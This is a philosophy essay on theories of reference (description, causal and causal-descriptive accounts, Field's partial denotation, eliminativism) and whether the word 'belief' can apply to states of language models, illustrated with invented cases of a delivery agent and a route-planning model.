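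A core small enough for everyone to accept may not pick out one thing. Suppose Anna and Victor agree only on the platitudes about evidence and speech. In the invented example, the sentence in the agent's file and the activity in its model both fit these perfectly, so they tie, whatever the weights. Lewis observed that a stronger theory is less likely to have several realisations and more likely to have none. Cutting the theory down to what nobody disputes therefore makes it more likely to have several and less likely to have none. If Anna and Victor instead accept all five platitudes but weigh them differently, they share a larger core, but it doesn't settle which machine has beliefs.

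Papineau argues that nothing decides exactly which assumptions belong in a theoretical definition. He thinks this usually does no harm, because different selections pick out the same referent, and he recommends tightening the definition when they don't. That seems right about the driver, for whom any reasonable selection from the five platitudes picks out the same state. It also explains why the machines cause trouble. According to Lewis, folk psychology developed over thousands of years in which people observed one another closely. They rarely had to decide which platitudes mattered most, because the roles mostly went together in the people they observed. So there may be no hidden rule for weighting the platitudes that Anna and Victor could discover.

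They might reply instead that they defer to other speakers. Someone who knows only that Feynman was a physicist can still refer to him, although many other people fit that description. Raatikainen, in *Theories of Reference*, says that some defenders of description theories handle such cases by putting the word itself into the description, as in "the person whom others call 'Feynman'". Similarly, Anna and Victor could both use "belief" for whatever state English speakers call belief, and their own theories would then not help fix its reference.

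This works for the company's manager, who can leave the meaning of the word to the researchers, but it cannot work for everyone. Raatikainen notes that nobody could introduce the name "Titanic" with the description "the thing to which 'Titanic' refers", because the name does not yet refer to anything. Likewise, someone's use of "belief" must have its reference fixed in another way. If that person is a specialist, the disagreement between Anna and Victor remains, since they are the specialists. If that person is an ordinary speaker, the shared core still lacks weights.

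Defenders of the causal theory say that later speakers need no such description. Raatikainen explains that, on their view of names, a speaker must intend to follow other people's use only when she picks the name up. After that she need not think about other speakers. The philosopher William Lycan rejected Lewis's account of "belief" in favour of a causal one. If he was right, Anna and Victor may have been referring to the same kind of state ever since they learned the word as children, whichever platitudes they have later given up.

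## Reference fixed by causal history

The only thing many people know about the logician Kurt Gödel is that he proved arithmetic incomplete. In *Naming and Necessity*, the philosopher Saul Kripke imagines that a man called Schmidt actually did the work, and that his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and the credit. Kripke thinks that people who credit Gödel with the proof would plainly still be talking about Gödel, and saying something false about him. They would be talking about Schmidt if "Gödel" referred to whoever fits the description they associate with the name.

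A name can refer to someone even if the description associated with it fits nobody. According to Kripke, biblical scholars think Jonah existed, but not because they think a big fish swallowed anyone.

### Naming and passing on

Kripke's alternative starts with what he calls an initial baptism. Parents look at a baby and say "We name that child William". The name refers to that baby because he is the one they are looking at and mean, so he doesn't have to fit a description. Friends who learn the name from the parents, and strangers who learn it from the friends, refer to William because a chain of uses leads back to the baptism. A learner who hears about Napoleon and decides to call her pet aardvark "Napoleon" starts a new chain. But someone who keeps to the old use need not remember who taught her the name, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998) points out.

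Kripke and the philosopher Hilary Putnam extended this account to words for natural kinds, groupings that exist independently of our classifications and support explanation and prediction. When someone points to a glass of water and says "By 'water' I mean that stuff", she means to name the whole kind, not just the sample in the glass. The word then applies to whatever has the same sort of internal structure as the samples, even if nobody yet knows what that structure is. Putnam (1970), in *Is Semantics Possible?*, gives lemons and acids as examples. A person who calls something an acid suggests that it will taste sour in weak solution, and also that some underlying nature explains the taste. Chemists learned that acids give up protons by studying acids, not by consulting the word's definition.

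### Twin Earth

Putnam (1973) makes his best-known argument for this view by imagining Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like ours except that a different liquid, which he calls XYZ, fills its seas and falls as rain. At normal temperatures and pressures, nobody can tell XYZ from water. English speakers there call it "water" and describe it as we describe ours, as a clear liquid that quenches thirst. Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that the word meant the same thing on both planets, but would correct themselves once they had analysed the liquid. In Putnam's view, our word refers to H₂O and theirs refers to XYZ, although both groups associate the same description with it.

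Some people would say instead that the visitors had discovered a second kind of water, as chemists did when they discovered heavy water. Cohen (2008) answers that our own samples contained heavy water all along, at about one part in 6,500. None of them contained XYZ, a different liquid in which people can also swim and wood also floats.

### Causes that nobody can see

Nobody can point to a belief as they can to a glass of water, but Kripke and Putnam hold that people can name an unobserved thing by pointing to its effects. Sankey reports Putnam's example of Benjamin Franklin, who feels a shock from a metal string attached to a kite that lightning has struck. Franklin could introduce "electricity" as the name of whatever caused that shock. He might be wrong about almost everything else, for instance in thinking that electricity is a fluid. Later physicists could replace his whole theory and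 still be talking about what he named.

If reference depends on the causal chain, a new theory can change the descriptions associated with a term without changing what it refers to. This gives Scheffler's reply to Kuhn and Feyerabend the support it needed.

Something like Franklin's procedure could explain how people learn the word "belief", although nobody held a ceremony to introduce it either. A child watches her grandfather search the wrong drawer for his glasses, and her mother says "He believes they're in there". The child takes "believes" to stand for whatever in him makes him look there. Anna and Victor both learned the word in some such way, as did the people they learned it from. On the causal theory, Anna can then come to think that belief is a set of dispositions, and Victor that it is a stored representation, without either of them changing what the word refers to.

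### Lycan on "belief"

William Lycan defended this view in *Judgement and Justification* (1988). In a passage quoted at length in *The Flight to Reference* (Bishop and Stich 1998), he says he would give up large parts of the common-sense theory of belief without concluding that we had stopped talking about belief. He thinks the word "points dimly toward a natural kind" that only a mature psychology will reveal, and that this kind may have only a few of the properties common sense attributes to beliefs. His view also provides an argument that beliefs exist, but one can accept his account of what "belief" refers to without accepting that argument.

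Lycan's own theory of belief resembles Victor's. Devitt (1990) explains in *On Removing Puzzles About Belief Ascription* that, for Lycan, to believe something is to store a mental sentence in a distinctive way, different from the way one stores a desire. But if Lycan is right about reference, his theory is a hypothesis about the kind that "belief" refers to and could turn out to be false, so neither Victor nor Anna could win their argument by appealing to a definition.

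Lycan expects "belief" to refer to "some kind of information-bearing inner state of a sentient being", meaning a being that can feel or experience things. If sentience is part of what fixes the reference of "belief", a machine that feels nothing has no beliefs, whatever else psychologists discover. But if Lycan is only predicting where psychologists will find this kind of state, they could later find it in something that isn't sentient.

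His wording favours the prediction, since he introduces the whole phrase with "I expect". Some of his other views also support that reading. In a review of the book, Stich says that Lycan sees a person as something like a corporation, whose departments contain smaller departments, and allows that the departments may have beliefs of their own. A department that serves the visual system, for example, might have a belief about which way the eyeballs are pointing. Presumably that department feels nothing, which suggests that Lycan doesn't require the believer itself to be sentient. But the department is still part of a sentient being, so this doesn't show that he would credit a wholly insentient machine with beliefs.

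Even if sentience helped to fix the reference of "belief", the word might still apply to things that aren't sentient. "The stuff in our rivers" may help to pick out samples of water, but a planet without rivers can still have water. Similarly, "the state that makes sentient creatures like us act as we do" might pick out samples of belief and leave open where else the kind occurs. To rule out insentient machines for good, we would have to show either that people mean the word to apply only to sentient beings, or that sentience is part of what makes beliefs the kind of state they are.

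### Where the causal theory needs help

On Kripke's original account, the baptism settles a name's reference once and for all, but names sometimes change their reference. "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and used it for the island, as we do now. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Michael Devitt's answer that people attach a name to its bearer many times, whenever they use it in the bearer's presence. After enough uses in the island's presence, "Madagascar" refers to the island.

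Sankey points out a drawback of any such answer. The causal theory was supposed to show that reference stays the same when theories change, but here later uses can alter it. "Belief" might therefore keep its reference when people first apply it to machines, yet refer to something else fifty years later. So far people have applied the word mostly to one another and to animals.

A second difficulty arises at the baptism itself. Sankey takes an example from Kim Sterelny, in which a traveller to Mars meets a catlike animal and names its kind "schmat". The animal is a schmat, but it is also a physical object, a living thing, a creature with a certain biochemistry, and an animal of a certain sex and age. Pointing at it, however carefully, doesn't settle which of these kinds the traveller is naming. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because she must name the animal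 as a member of one kind rather than another. To do that, she needs some description, for instance that "schmat" is to be the name of a species.

"Phlogiston" raises a different problem, because there is no phlogiston for it to refer to. If a chemist had pointed to a fire and said "By 'phlogiston' I mean whatever causes that", the word would have referred to oxygen, which helps to cause fire, and the believers in phlogiston would have been right that it exists. Similarly, if "belief" meant only "whatever inner state causes this behaviour", eliminativists would be wrong as long as behaviour had any inner causes. The phrase would not even separate beliefs from desires, since the man with the umbrella carries it because of both a belief and a desire.

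Sankey's solution is a causal-descriptive theory. It keeps the samples and the chain, but adds a description of the causal role the unobserved thing is supposed to play, and it lets later uses affect reference. Phlogiston was supposed to be a substance that leaves a thing as it burns. Neither oxygen nor anything else does that, so the word refers to nothing. For "belief", the description might be "the inner state that carries information about the world and, together with what the person wants, causes this behavior". That description excludes desires. It also makes eliminativism a real possibility, since there may be no such state.

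Less has to be true here than on Lewis's theory, because the samples help fix the reference. A short description can be enough, but someone still has to decide what it includes. If it requires a belief to guide action, the state that Victor's probe found in the route-planning model is not a belief, because the model keeps sending drivers over the bridge. If it requires only that the state carry information, the state may qualify. Lewis's problem of how to weigh the platitudes therefore returns, though with fewer platitudes.

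Hensel argues in *Troubles With the Natural-Kind Approach* that leaving the description out altogether also creates a problem. He describes a pattern in which a critic shows that nothing has some property that beliefs are supposed to have, and a defender replies that beliefs never needed it, because "belief" names a natural kind and people can be wrong about natural kinds. For example, one critic argued that a belief must be a single state that governs both what a person says and what she does, and that no mental state does this. Defenders have proposed instead that a person can store "Marty loves cheesecake" in one place and "Marty hates cheesecake" in another, and act on whichever the situation calls up. By the same reasoning, the route-planning model could believe both that the bridge is closed and that it is open.

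Perhaps people really are like that. But if a defender can give up any property at all, it is hard to say what she still claims when she says that beliefs exist. Hensel proposes stating which psychological laws a belief has to obey. I think he is right that we must state some, and Sankey's repair needs at least one or two anyway.

### What kind of thing is a human belief a sample of?

The qua problem is especially serious for "belief". Take the driver who has read that the bridge is closed and turns off before she reaches it. Her state belongs to at least three kinds:

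- a state of human brain cells
- a state in which an animal stores information that it uses to get about, like a crow's memory of where it hid some food
- a state with a certain functional role, which evidence produces and which leads to actions and further conclusions

Nearly every human sample of belief belongs to all three, so the samples cannot tell us which kind the word names.

If "belief" names the human neural state, no language model has beliefs, however it behaves. A model's states might have similar effects to beliefs, as XYZ does to water, but their underlying structure would be different. Crows would be doubtful cases, since their brains are structured somewhat differently from ours.

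If "belief" names a kind of animal state, crows have beliefs but language models, as things stand, do not. Whether the kind could include machine states, though, depends on what makes the animals' states alike. If they are alike because they evolved to keep a living body safe, models are excluded. If they are alike only in tracking the world and guiding behaviour, training might produce such states in a machine, and the kind would never have been limited to animals.

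If "belief" names the functional kind, a language model can have beliefs, and whether it has a particular belief depends on what its states do. There is a fair case that a model believes the bridge is closed if it reads the notice, answers that the bridge is closed and infers that the bus isn't running. The case that the route-planning model believes "closed" is much weaker.

Psychology doesn't help much in choosing between these kinds. Chemistry could choose for gold because atomic number explains so much about it that no rival grouping looked as good, but the candidates for belief each explain something different. The neural kind helps to explain why a stroke can destroy a memory, and the functional kind explains why the driver and her neighbour, whose brains differ in countless details, both turn off at the same junction. The intentions of earlier speakers don't help much either, because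 they wanted a word for explaining what people do and until recently had little reason to ask whether it should cover a machine.

### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, argues for the functional kind by comparing two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes the information he needs in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address in the notebook and walks there too.

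Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her. He always has the notebook with him, uses it without hesitation and trusts what is written in it. They grant that people may ordinarily use "belief" more narrowly, but argue that the word picks out something more like a natural kind if it covers both cases, since the same explanation then works for why each of them walked to 53rd Street.

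If they are right, the functional kind has an advantage over the neural one. Otto is also a better example than a machine, because he lives among the people from whom we learned the word. In that respect he is more like heavy water, which occurs in the water around us, than like XYZ, which is found only on Twin Earth.

One objection is that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook until he reads it, and only then believes that the museum is on 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers reply that this adds an unnecessary step. Nobody explains Inga's walk by saying that she believed the address was in her memory, and Otto uses his notebook so habitually that he doesn't think about it any more than she thinks about her memory.

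Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that human memory has features that notebooks lack. For example, people who have just heard a list of words tend to recall the first and last ones best, and a written list shows no such effect. Psychologists who study memory therefore have good reason to classify Inga's memory and Otto's notebook entry differently, though someone who wants to predict where Inga and Otto will be this afternoon has good reason to group them together. The objection shows that a narrower kind, which excludes Otto's entry, is worth having, but it leaves open whether "belief" refers to that kind.

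A further difficulty, which matters more for machines, is that the argument moves only one piece of stored information out of Otto's head. He still perceives the street, wants to see the exhibition and understands what he has written. At most, the argument shows that a belief need not be made of brain cells. It gives no reason to think that a notebook could have beliefs by itself.

The delivery agent comes closest to Otto, since it looks up "The bridge is closed" in a file and steers its van accordingly. Crediting it with a belief on these grounds also requires assuming that the rest of the program can do for the file what the rest of Otto does for the notebook. The comparison gives no support for crediting the route-planning model with a belief, because if Otto's notebook said 53rd Street and he kept walking to 51st, Clark and Chalmers would have no reason to count the entry as his belief.

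### If belief is not a natural kind

All this assumes that the word names a kind. Chemists found that "jade" covers two different minerals. The word still refers, and jewellers can still be right that a ring is jade. But the two minerals share no hidden nature that could settle whether a third green stone should count.

Krzysztof Posłajko thinks that "belief" is in a similar position. *Unreal Beliefs* (2025), an issue of Studia Semiotyczne about his book, sums up his view as the claim that beliefs exist but are not real. He means that people often speak truly when they say what someone believes, just as they do when they call something a chair, although neither word picks out a natural kind. He thinks talk of belief concerns fairly superficial facts about how people are disposed to think, act and experience things. This would favour Anna's way of investigating the bridge case over Victor's,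 since nobody has to take a chair apart to find out whether it is one. The probe might still help to predict what the model will do next, but it couldn't reveal a belief that showed in none of the model's dispositions.

Other contributors to the issue answer that belief can be a natural kind in a less demanding sense. Tadeusz Zawidzki uses Richard Boyd's idea that a natural kind is a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together. He suggests that for belief, the mechanism could be natural selection or the pressure that community members put on one another to live up to what they say. A machine's states would then belong to the kind if the same mechanism, or a similar enough one, kept their properties together. Devin Sanchez Curry proposes that belief is a social kind that our practice of interpreting one another creates.

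Hensel doubts that such looser accounts can do what their defenders want. The strict account requires natural kinds to have sharp boundaries and a place in a single hierarchy, but even respectable scientific kinds fail to meet these requirements. Biologists, for example, use more than twenty concepts of species, which divide living things differently. The looser accounts judge a kind mainly by the predictions it supports. But doctors made what seemed to be successful predictions about choleric people for well over a thousand years, and few would now say that choleric people are a natural kind.

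He also draws a consequence for the causal theory. If many kinds overlap in the same samples, people must already know enough to say which kind they mean before they can attach a word to it and leave its nature for later scientists to discover. Scientists' interests partly determine which of the kinds they go on to study. Anna and Victor could then trace their word back to the same human samples and find several kinds there, and nothing in the word's history would settle which kind they had been talking about.

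## Terms whose reference is only partly settled

In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), Hartry Field argued that people can say true things with a word even if nothing settles which of two things it refers to. His example was Newton's word "mass". He argued that it partially denoted two different quantities, rather than denoting nothing, and that much of what Newton said with it was true.

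Field claims that reference is indeterminate for particular words, where later scientists find two good candidates for what earlier scientists had assumed was a single thing. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this claim is narrower than the view, held by some philosophers, that reference is indeterminate everywhere.

### Newton's "mass"

A body's rest mass is the mass that someone moving with it would measure. Its relativistic mass is its rest mass multiplied by 1/√(1 − v²/c²), where v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light.

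Suppose a body with a rest mass of 1 kg passes a laboratory at 0.6 of the speed of light. Its relativistic mass is its rest mass multiplied by 1/√(1 − 0.36), or 1.25. That gives 1.25 kg in the laboratory's frame of reference, the standpoint from which the staff measure positions and speeds. In a frame that moves with the body, its speed is zero and its relativistic mass is 1 kg.

Newton held that momentum equals mass times velocity. According to relativity, this body's momentum in the laboratory frame is 0.75, in units of one kilogram times the speed of light. Multiplying its velocity by its relativistic mass gives this value (1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75), but using its rest mass gives 0.6.

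Newton also held that a body's mass is the same in every frame. That is true of rest mass, which is 1 kg in both frames, but false of relativistic mass, which is 1.25 kg in one frame and 1 kg in the other.

So each quantity fits only one of Newton's principles. Field saw no basis for choosing one quantity over the other, but he thought that Newtonians had said many true things about mass. A Newtonian who put an object on a pan balance and reported that its mass was between 1.21 and 1.22 kg was right on either reading.

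Field therefore proposed reading the sentence once for each candidate, with the word standing for the same candidate throughout. The sentence is true if it is true on both readings and false if it is false on both. Otherwise it is neither, or "unsettled" for short. Newton's two principles are each unsettled, but the sentence that joins them with "and" is false, because no single quantity satisfies both.

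This differs from ordinary ambiguity. A physicist may use "mass" for rest mass in one lecture and relativistic mass in the next, and a student can ask her which she means. Nobody could have asked Newton, who did not know there were two quantities to choose from. They hardly differ at the speeds he dealt with. The relativistic mass of a 1 kg body moving at 30 metres per second is about five trillionths of a gram greater than its rest mass.

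### Priestley's air

Philip Kitcher prefers to settle reference one utterance at a time. His best-known example is the chemist Joseph Priestley, who in the 1770s heated a red compound of mercury and collected a gas, now known to be oxygen, in which things burned unusually well. Priestley thought a flame goes out when the air around it can hold no more phlogiston, so he took the gas to be air without phlogiston and called it "dephlogisticated air".

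As Bishop and Stich explain, Kitcher thinks the reference of an utterance depends on the speaker's main intention at that moment. She may intend to pick out whatever fits a description, something in front of her, or whatever she or others used the word for earlier. On this view, when Priestley said "dephlogisticated air", he referred to nothing if he meant "air without the substance that burning things give off", but to oxygen if he meant the gas that he and his mice had been breathing. When he referred to oxygen, he could truly say that dephlogisticated air supports burning better than ordinary air does. Bishop and Stich object that Kitcher never justifies this step from reference to truth.

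Field holds that each of Newton's uses of "mass" refers partly to one quantity and partly to another. Kitcher holds that each of Priestley's uses of "dephlogisticated air" refers to one thing or to nothing, and that the reference varies only from one use to another. Kitcher wrote in 1978 that he had found no convincing historical example that called for Field's idea, but he and Kyle Stanford proposed one in 2000.

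Kitcher's account is weakest where it relies on the speaker's main intention. Priestley thought that the gas in his jar and air without phlogiston were the same thing. If someone had asked which of them he meant, he would not have seen the point of the question. Stathis Psillos objects that Kitcher divides an intention that Priestley never divided. The objection is stronger when Priestley is at his desk writing about airs in general than when he is watching a mouse breathe the gas, because in the second case he plainly means to talk about what is in the jar.

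### "Belief" between two candidates

The reference of "belief" may now be only partly settled, as that of "mass" was before Einstein. Suppose "belief" partially denotes both Anna's dispositions to act and Victor's stored representation. Then "She believes that the bridge is closed" has two readings, and both are true of the driver who read the council notice and took another road.

The route-planning model has the representation but not the dispositions. The bridge is closed. Let us assume that, on the disposition reading, sending drivers over the bridge is enough for the model to believe that the bridge is open. Let us also assume that the model does not store a representation of the bridge as open.

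| Sentence about X | X = driver, both readings | X = model, disposition reading | X = model, representation reading | X = model, by Field's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X believes that the bridge is closed | true | false | true | unsettled |
| X believes that the bridge is open | false | true | false | unsettled |
| What X believes about the bridge is correct | true | false | true | unsettled |
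| X acts on what it believes about the bridge | true | true | false | unsettled |
| What X believes about the bridge is correct, and X acts on it | true | false | false | false |
| X believes that the bridge is closed, or X believes that it is open | true | true | true | true |

The driver's case is settled, but the sentence Anna and Victor argue about is unsettled for the model. Anna's denial of it is also unsettled, because it is true on one reading and false on the other. If Anna and Victor are both using the everyday word, neither has said anything true or false about the model, though both may have said true things about drivers.

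Like the conjunction of Newton's two principles, the fifth sentence is false as a whole, although each of its halves is unsettled. This may be useful to the company's manager, who wants an assistant that is right about the bridge and acts accordingly. She can conclude that she doesn't have one even if no one has settled what "belief" means.

The last sentence is harder to accept. It is true that the model believes one thing or the other, but there is no fact about which. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to doubt Field's rule, or at least that people use "or" as the rule requires.

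The table also relies on "disposition" and "representation" having a settled reference. Field suspected that many current scientific terms lack one. If nothing settles whether a representation that vanishes at the end of a conversation counts as stored, some entries marked "true" are unsettled too.

On Kitcher's approach, "belief" can refer to different things in different remarks, or to nothing. Suppose Victor points at the probe's output and says, "That belief appeared as soon as the notice went in." He means the state the probe has detected, so he refers to the representation. Anna, looking at a map of the day's journeys, says, "Its belief about the bridge sent forty drivers on a detour." She refers to the disposition. The manager, who has seen neither the output nor the map, says that the model's belief will keep drivers off the bridge. If she means a single state that both stores the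 notice and directs the routes, she refers to nothing in the model, just as Priestley referred to nothing when he had phlogiston in mind.

Anna's and Victor's remarks are both true and don't conflict. But in their original argument, they may each have intended only to use "belief" as other English speakers do. If so, Kitcher would trace the word back to earlier speakers, who applied it to people who had both the representation and the dispositions. This raises Field's problem again, so Kitcher's account works best when a speaker intends something more specific than following common usage.

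### How a new case can settle the matter

Mark Wilson, in *Predicate Meets Property* (1982), imagines isolated islanders who have a word for birds and have never seen an aeroplane. When an aeroplane flies in and lands, they call it a great silver bird, and from then on they count aeroplanes as birds.

Suppose instead that the aeroplane had crashed out of sight in the forest and the islanders had found it months later with the crew living inside. They would have called it a house, and might well have kept denying that it was a bird even after learning that such things could fly. In both stories the islanders think they are using "bird" as they always have. Wilson argues that their earlier usage doesn't make one verdict right and the other wrong. Whether the word's extension came to include aeroplanes depended on how the islanders happened to meet the first one.

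The same could happen with "belief". Suppose the company has two depots. At one, engineers introduce the model with a screen of probe readings headed "Beliefs". At the other, the staff know the model only from its routes. A year later, the two depots use the word differently, though nobody remembers deciding to. People at the first say that the model believes the bridge is closed and ignores its own belief, while people at the second say that it believes the bridge is open.

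Joseph LaPorte argues in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004) that scientists often refine kind terms in a similar way, then describe the result as a discovery about what the word meant all along. On the usual account of jade, chemists discovered that the word had always covered two minerals. In LaPorte's version, Chinese craftsmen had worked one of them, nephrite, for thousands of years before the other, jadeite, reached them in quantity from Burma in the eighteenth century. They could tell it was a different stone but came to call it jade anyway, and they would not have been wrong about jade if they had refused.

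Physicists have refined "mass" too. Brown (2007), in *On the concept of mass in relativity*, reports that physicists had used relativistic mass less and less over the previous fifteen years, and that those who preferred rest mass called it "mass". He describes a debate about which definition was more logical and less confusing for beginners. Both sides could agree about how a fast body would behave. Einstein had written in a letter that it was not proper to speak of the relativistic mass of a moving body, though Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, complains that a common English translation makes this advice sound stricter than it was.

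In the newer usage of "mass", "Mass is the same in every frame" is true and "Momentum equals mass times velocity" is false. If Field is right, neither sentence had a settled truth value when Newton used it, so the newer usage doesn't show that he was right about the first and wrong about the second.

Papineau doubts that any principle governs which way such choices go. Physicists once thought that electricity was a fluid that flowed between bodies, and that heat was another fluid, caloric. After rejecting both theories, they said that electricity exists but isn't a fluid, and that caloric doesn't exist. Papineau suspects that theorists kept a term when they wanted to continue their predecessors' tradition, and denied that the thing existed when they wanted to break with that tradition.

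Papineau gives "belief" as a possible case of the same sort. Many people assume that a belief has a certain internal causal structure, but it may be unsettled whether this assumption is part of the word's definition. If it is unsettled, and brain scientists find that the states that otherwise qualify as beliefs lack this structure, then it is also unsettled whether people have beliefs. Psychologists could say that beliefs are simpler than anyone had thought, or that there are none. Papineau sees no threat to science in this, because professional rivalry would determine only how to use a word whose earlier use had left the question open, and scientists would still rely on evidence to find out what is in the brain.

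### Could a deeper kind have settled it already?

A defender of the causal theory may object that the islanders who called the aeroplane a bird could have been mistaken. If their ancestors had used the word for animals of the same kind as the local gulls, then it already excluded aeroplanes, which share no ancestry with gulls, even though nobody on the island had heard of common descent. Wilson's example works only if the islanders did not intend the word that way, or if nothing settled whether they did.

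John Earman and Arthur Fine made a similar case about physics in 1977, arguing that Newton's "mass" had referred to rest mass all along. On that reading, his formula for momentum still works if we time the body's journey with a clock that travels with it. In the earlier example, that clock runs slow by a factor of 1.25, so dividing the distance the body covers in the laboratory by the time on the clock gives 0.75 of the speed of light. Multiplying this by the rest mass of 1 kg gives the correct momentum. But this only moves the problem from "mass" to "velocity", because Newton didn't choose between the two ways of timing a journey any more than he chose between the two kinds of mass.

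Norton (2010), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, argues more generally that a term can still refer when the theory using it is partly wrong. If coins weigh about 5 grams each and a bag of them weighs 51 grams, the bag holds ten coins. The extra gram doesn't matter, because a bag can't hold 10.2 coins. Similarly, he thinks, a theory can be wrong about mass and still refer to it, as long as there is nothing else nearby to refer to. Newton's theory and Einstein's agree almost exactly about the mass of the moon, and Norton thinks this is enough for both to refer to the same property.

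This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that Newton and Einstein had no common subject, but a weaker one to Field, whose point is that relativity has two quantities that Newton's "mass" could refer to. Their values for the moon are also almost identical, so weighing the moon cannot show which one Newton meant.

For "belief", a deeper kind would have to explain why representations and dispositions go together in people. It could be a mechanism that stores information and makes it available for planning, speech and inference. If psychologists found such a mechanism, and it explained much more about human thought than either Anna's dispositions or Victor's representations do on their own, then "belief" might have referred to states of that mechanism all along.

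The argument about the model would then have had an answer from the start. If the state that the probe detects has no influence on the routes or on anything else the model does, Victor was wrong to call it a belief, and Anna was right to deny that the model believes the bridge is closed. But she would have been wrong to say that it believes the bridge is open if it sent drivers across because of something else, such as an old map, rather than a mechanism of this kind.

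Psychologists would have to find out whether there is such a mechanism, and they may find several. Papineau notes that when biologists looked for what "gene" refers to, they found that various kinds of stretches of DNA met the undisputed criteria, so they needed further criteria to choose among them. If the same happens with "belief", more research will leave Anna and Victor with more candidates than they started with.

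## Arguments from reference to existence

So far, Anna and Victor have had too many candidates for what "belief" refers to. Eliminativists think there are no candidates, and that no human or machine has ever believed anything. Their conclusion depends on a theory of reference, so a philosopher with a different theory can accept all their criticisms of folk psychology and still think that beliefs exist.

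### The eliminativist's argument

The philosopher Paul Churchland published the best-known case for eliminativism in 1981. He treated folk psychology as a set of rough laws, such as that someone who believes one thing, and believes that it implies another, will usually believe the other too, or that someone who wants a result, and believes that an action will bring it about, will usually perform the action. Pinder (2016) recounts in *Folk Semantic Intuitions, Arguments from Reference and Eliminative Materialism* that Churchland complained that folk psychology fails to explain a great deal, that it has not improved in at least twenty-five centuries, and that its categories do not match those of the physical sciences. Churchland expected neuroscience to replace it.

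But a false theory can be about something real. People once held badly false theories of the stars, and the stars existed all the same. An eliminativist therefore needs a premise about reference. Bishop and Stich set out the whole argument roughly like this:

1. Folk psychology is an empirical theory, and "belief" is one of its theoretical terms.
2. Folk psychology is radically false.
3. A theoretical term refers to whatever has most of the properties that the theory specifies, so the central terms of a radically false theory refer to nothing.
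4. So "is a belief" refers to nothing.
5. Something is a belief if and only if "is a belief" refers to it.
6. So there are no beliefs.

The third premise is a description theory like Lewis's, which allows for small errors. Stich points out in *Do True Believers Exist?* that it has to, because every theory that people now accept probably contains a few false claims. If a few false claims were enough to leave a theory's terms without reference, probably nothing that anyone now believes in would exist.

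The eliminativist must also rule out a better theory of beliefs. Cohnitz (2007), in *What is Wrong with Arguments from Reference?*, imagines an eccentric scientist who works alone on a badly mistaken theory of quarks. Nobody would conclude from his mistakes that there are no quarks, because other physicists have a good theory of them. Likewise, if psychologists had a true theory of belief, the failure of the everyday theory would not matter much. Churchland thought they would never have one, because he expected neuroscience to do without beliefs.

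### The same premises with a causal theory

Lycan accepts the first premise and allows that the second could turn out to be true. But he rejects the third, because he holds that "belief" refers through its causal history. Without that premise, the eliminativist's conclusion does not follow.

Lycan also expects psychologists to find a kind of inner state at the other end of the causal chain. If they do, "is a belief" refers to states of that kind. By the fifth line of the eliminativist's own argument, those states are beliefs, so beliefs exist.

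This conclusion needs more than the causal theory. Cohnitz gives the example of an astronomer who posits and names an unseen star to explain odd readings, when his instruments were faulty and there is no star. On any plausible causal theory, the name refers to nothing, since he did not mean to name a fault in his instruments. "Belief" could also refer to nothing. Cohnitz therefore reads Lycan as relying on what Lycan expects psychologists to find, not on the causal theory alone. Switching to the causal theory takes us only from "there are no beliefs" to "there may be some".

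### Bishop and Stich's objection

Bishop and Stich call this way of arguing "the flight to reference". A philosopher adopts a theory of how words relate to things, uses it to show whether a word refers, and then draws a conclusion about what exists. Both the eliminativist and Lycan take the last step using the principle that something is a belief if and only if "is a belief" refers to it.

Bishop and Stich accept this principle. They think that a relation between words and things must satisfy it to be reference. They object that neither side has shown that its own relation satisfies it.

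Suppose psychologists discover a kind of inner state, K, that has caused people to talk of "beliefs" throughout history but has few of the properties that folk psychology ascribes to beliefs. Suppose also that there are no other candidates for the referent. Then "is a belief" refers to nothing if the description theory is true, but to K states if the causal theory is true.

| | Description theory | Causal theory |
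|---|---|---|
| What "is a belief" refers to | nothing | K states |
| Is the principle true if K states are beliefs? | no | yes |
| Is the principle true if K states are not beliefs? | yes | no |

The two theories can't both satisfy the principle. We could tell from this case which of them does only if we already knew whether K states are beliefs, which is what the argument was meant to establish. Bishop and Stich leave open that someone could find another way to tell, but say that, as far as they know, nobody has tried.

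Some philosophers avoid the problem by denying that reference is a substantial relation. On a deflationary account, such as Paul Horwich's or the one Hartry Field came to hold, sentences of the form "Something is a pig if and only if 'is a pig' refers to it" say all there is to say about reference in general. A deflationist doesn't have to argue for the principle about belief, because it is part of what she means by "refers". But she can't use it to find out what exists. Asked whether "is a belief" refers to the state that the probe found in the route-planning model, she can only answer that it does if that state is a belief.

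### Is there really a gap?

Cohnitz replies that the description theory and the causal theory each imply the principle. Someone who holds a description theory of her own language must apply it to the word "beliefs" when she says "Beliefs exist", as well as when she puts the word in quotation marks. "Beliefs exist" then means that something fits the description well enough, which is also the condition for "belief" to refer. The same reasoning applies to the causal theory. We get a mismatch only if we apply one theory to the quoted word and the other to the unquoted one.

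Some theories of reference would violate the principle. On these theories, "Pegasus" can refer to a horse that doesn't exist. But neither the eliminativist nor Lycan holds such a theory.

Cohnitz is right about anyone who has already accepted one of the two theories for her own word "belief". She can't agree that the word refers to K states and still wonder whether they are beliefs. But this doesn't settle which theory to accept. Cohnitz suggests judging the theories by how well they work for other words. If the causal theory gives the right results for "water", "gold" and "Jonah", we can trust it for "belief" without first deciding whether beliefs exist.

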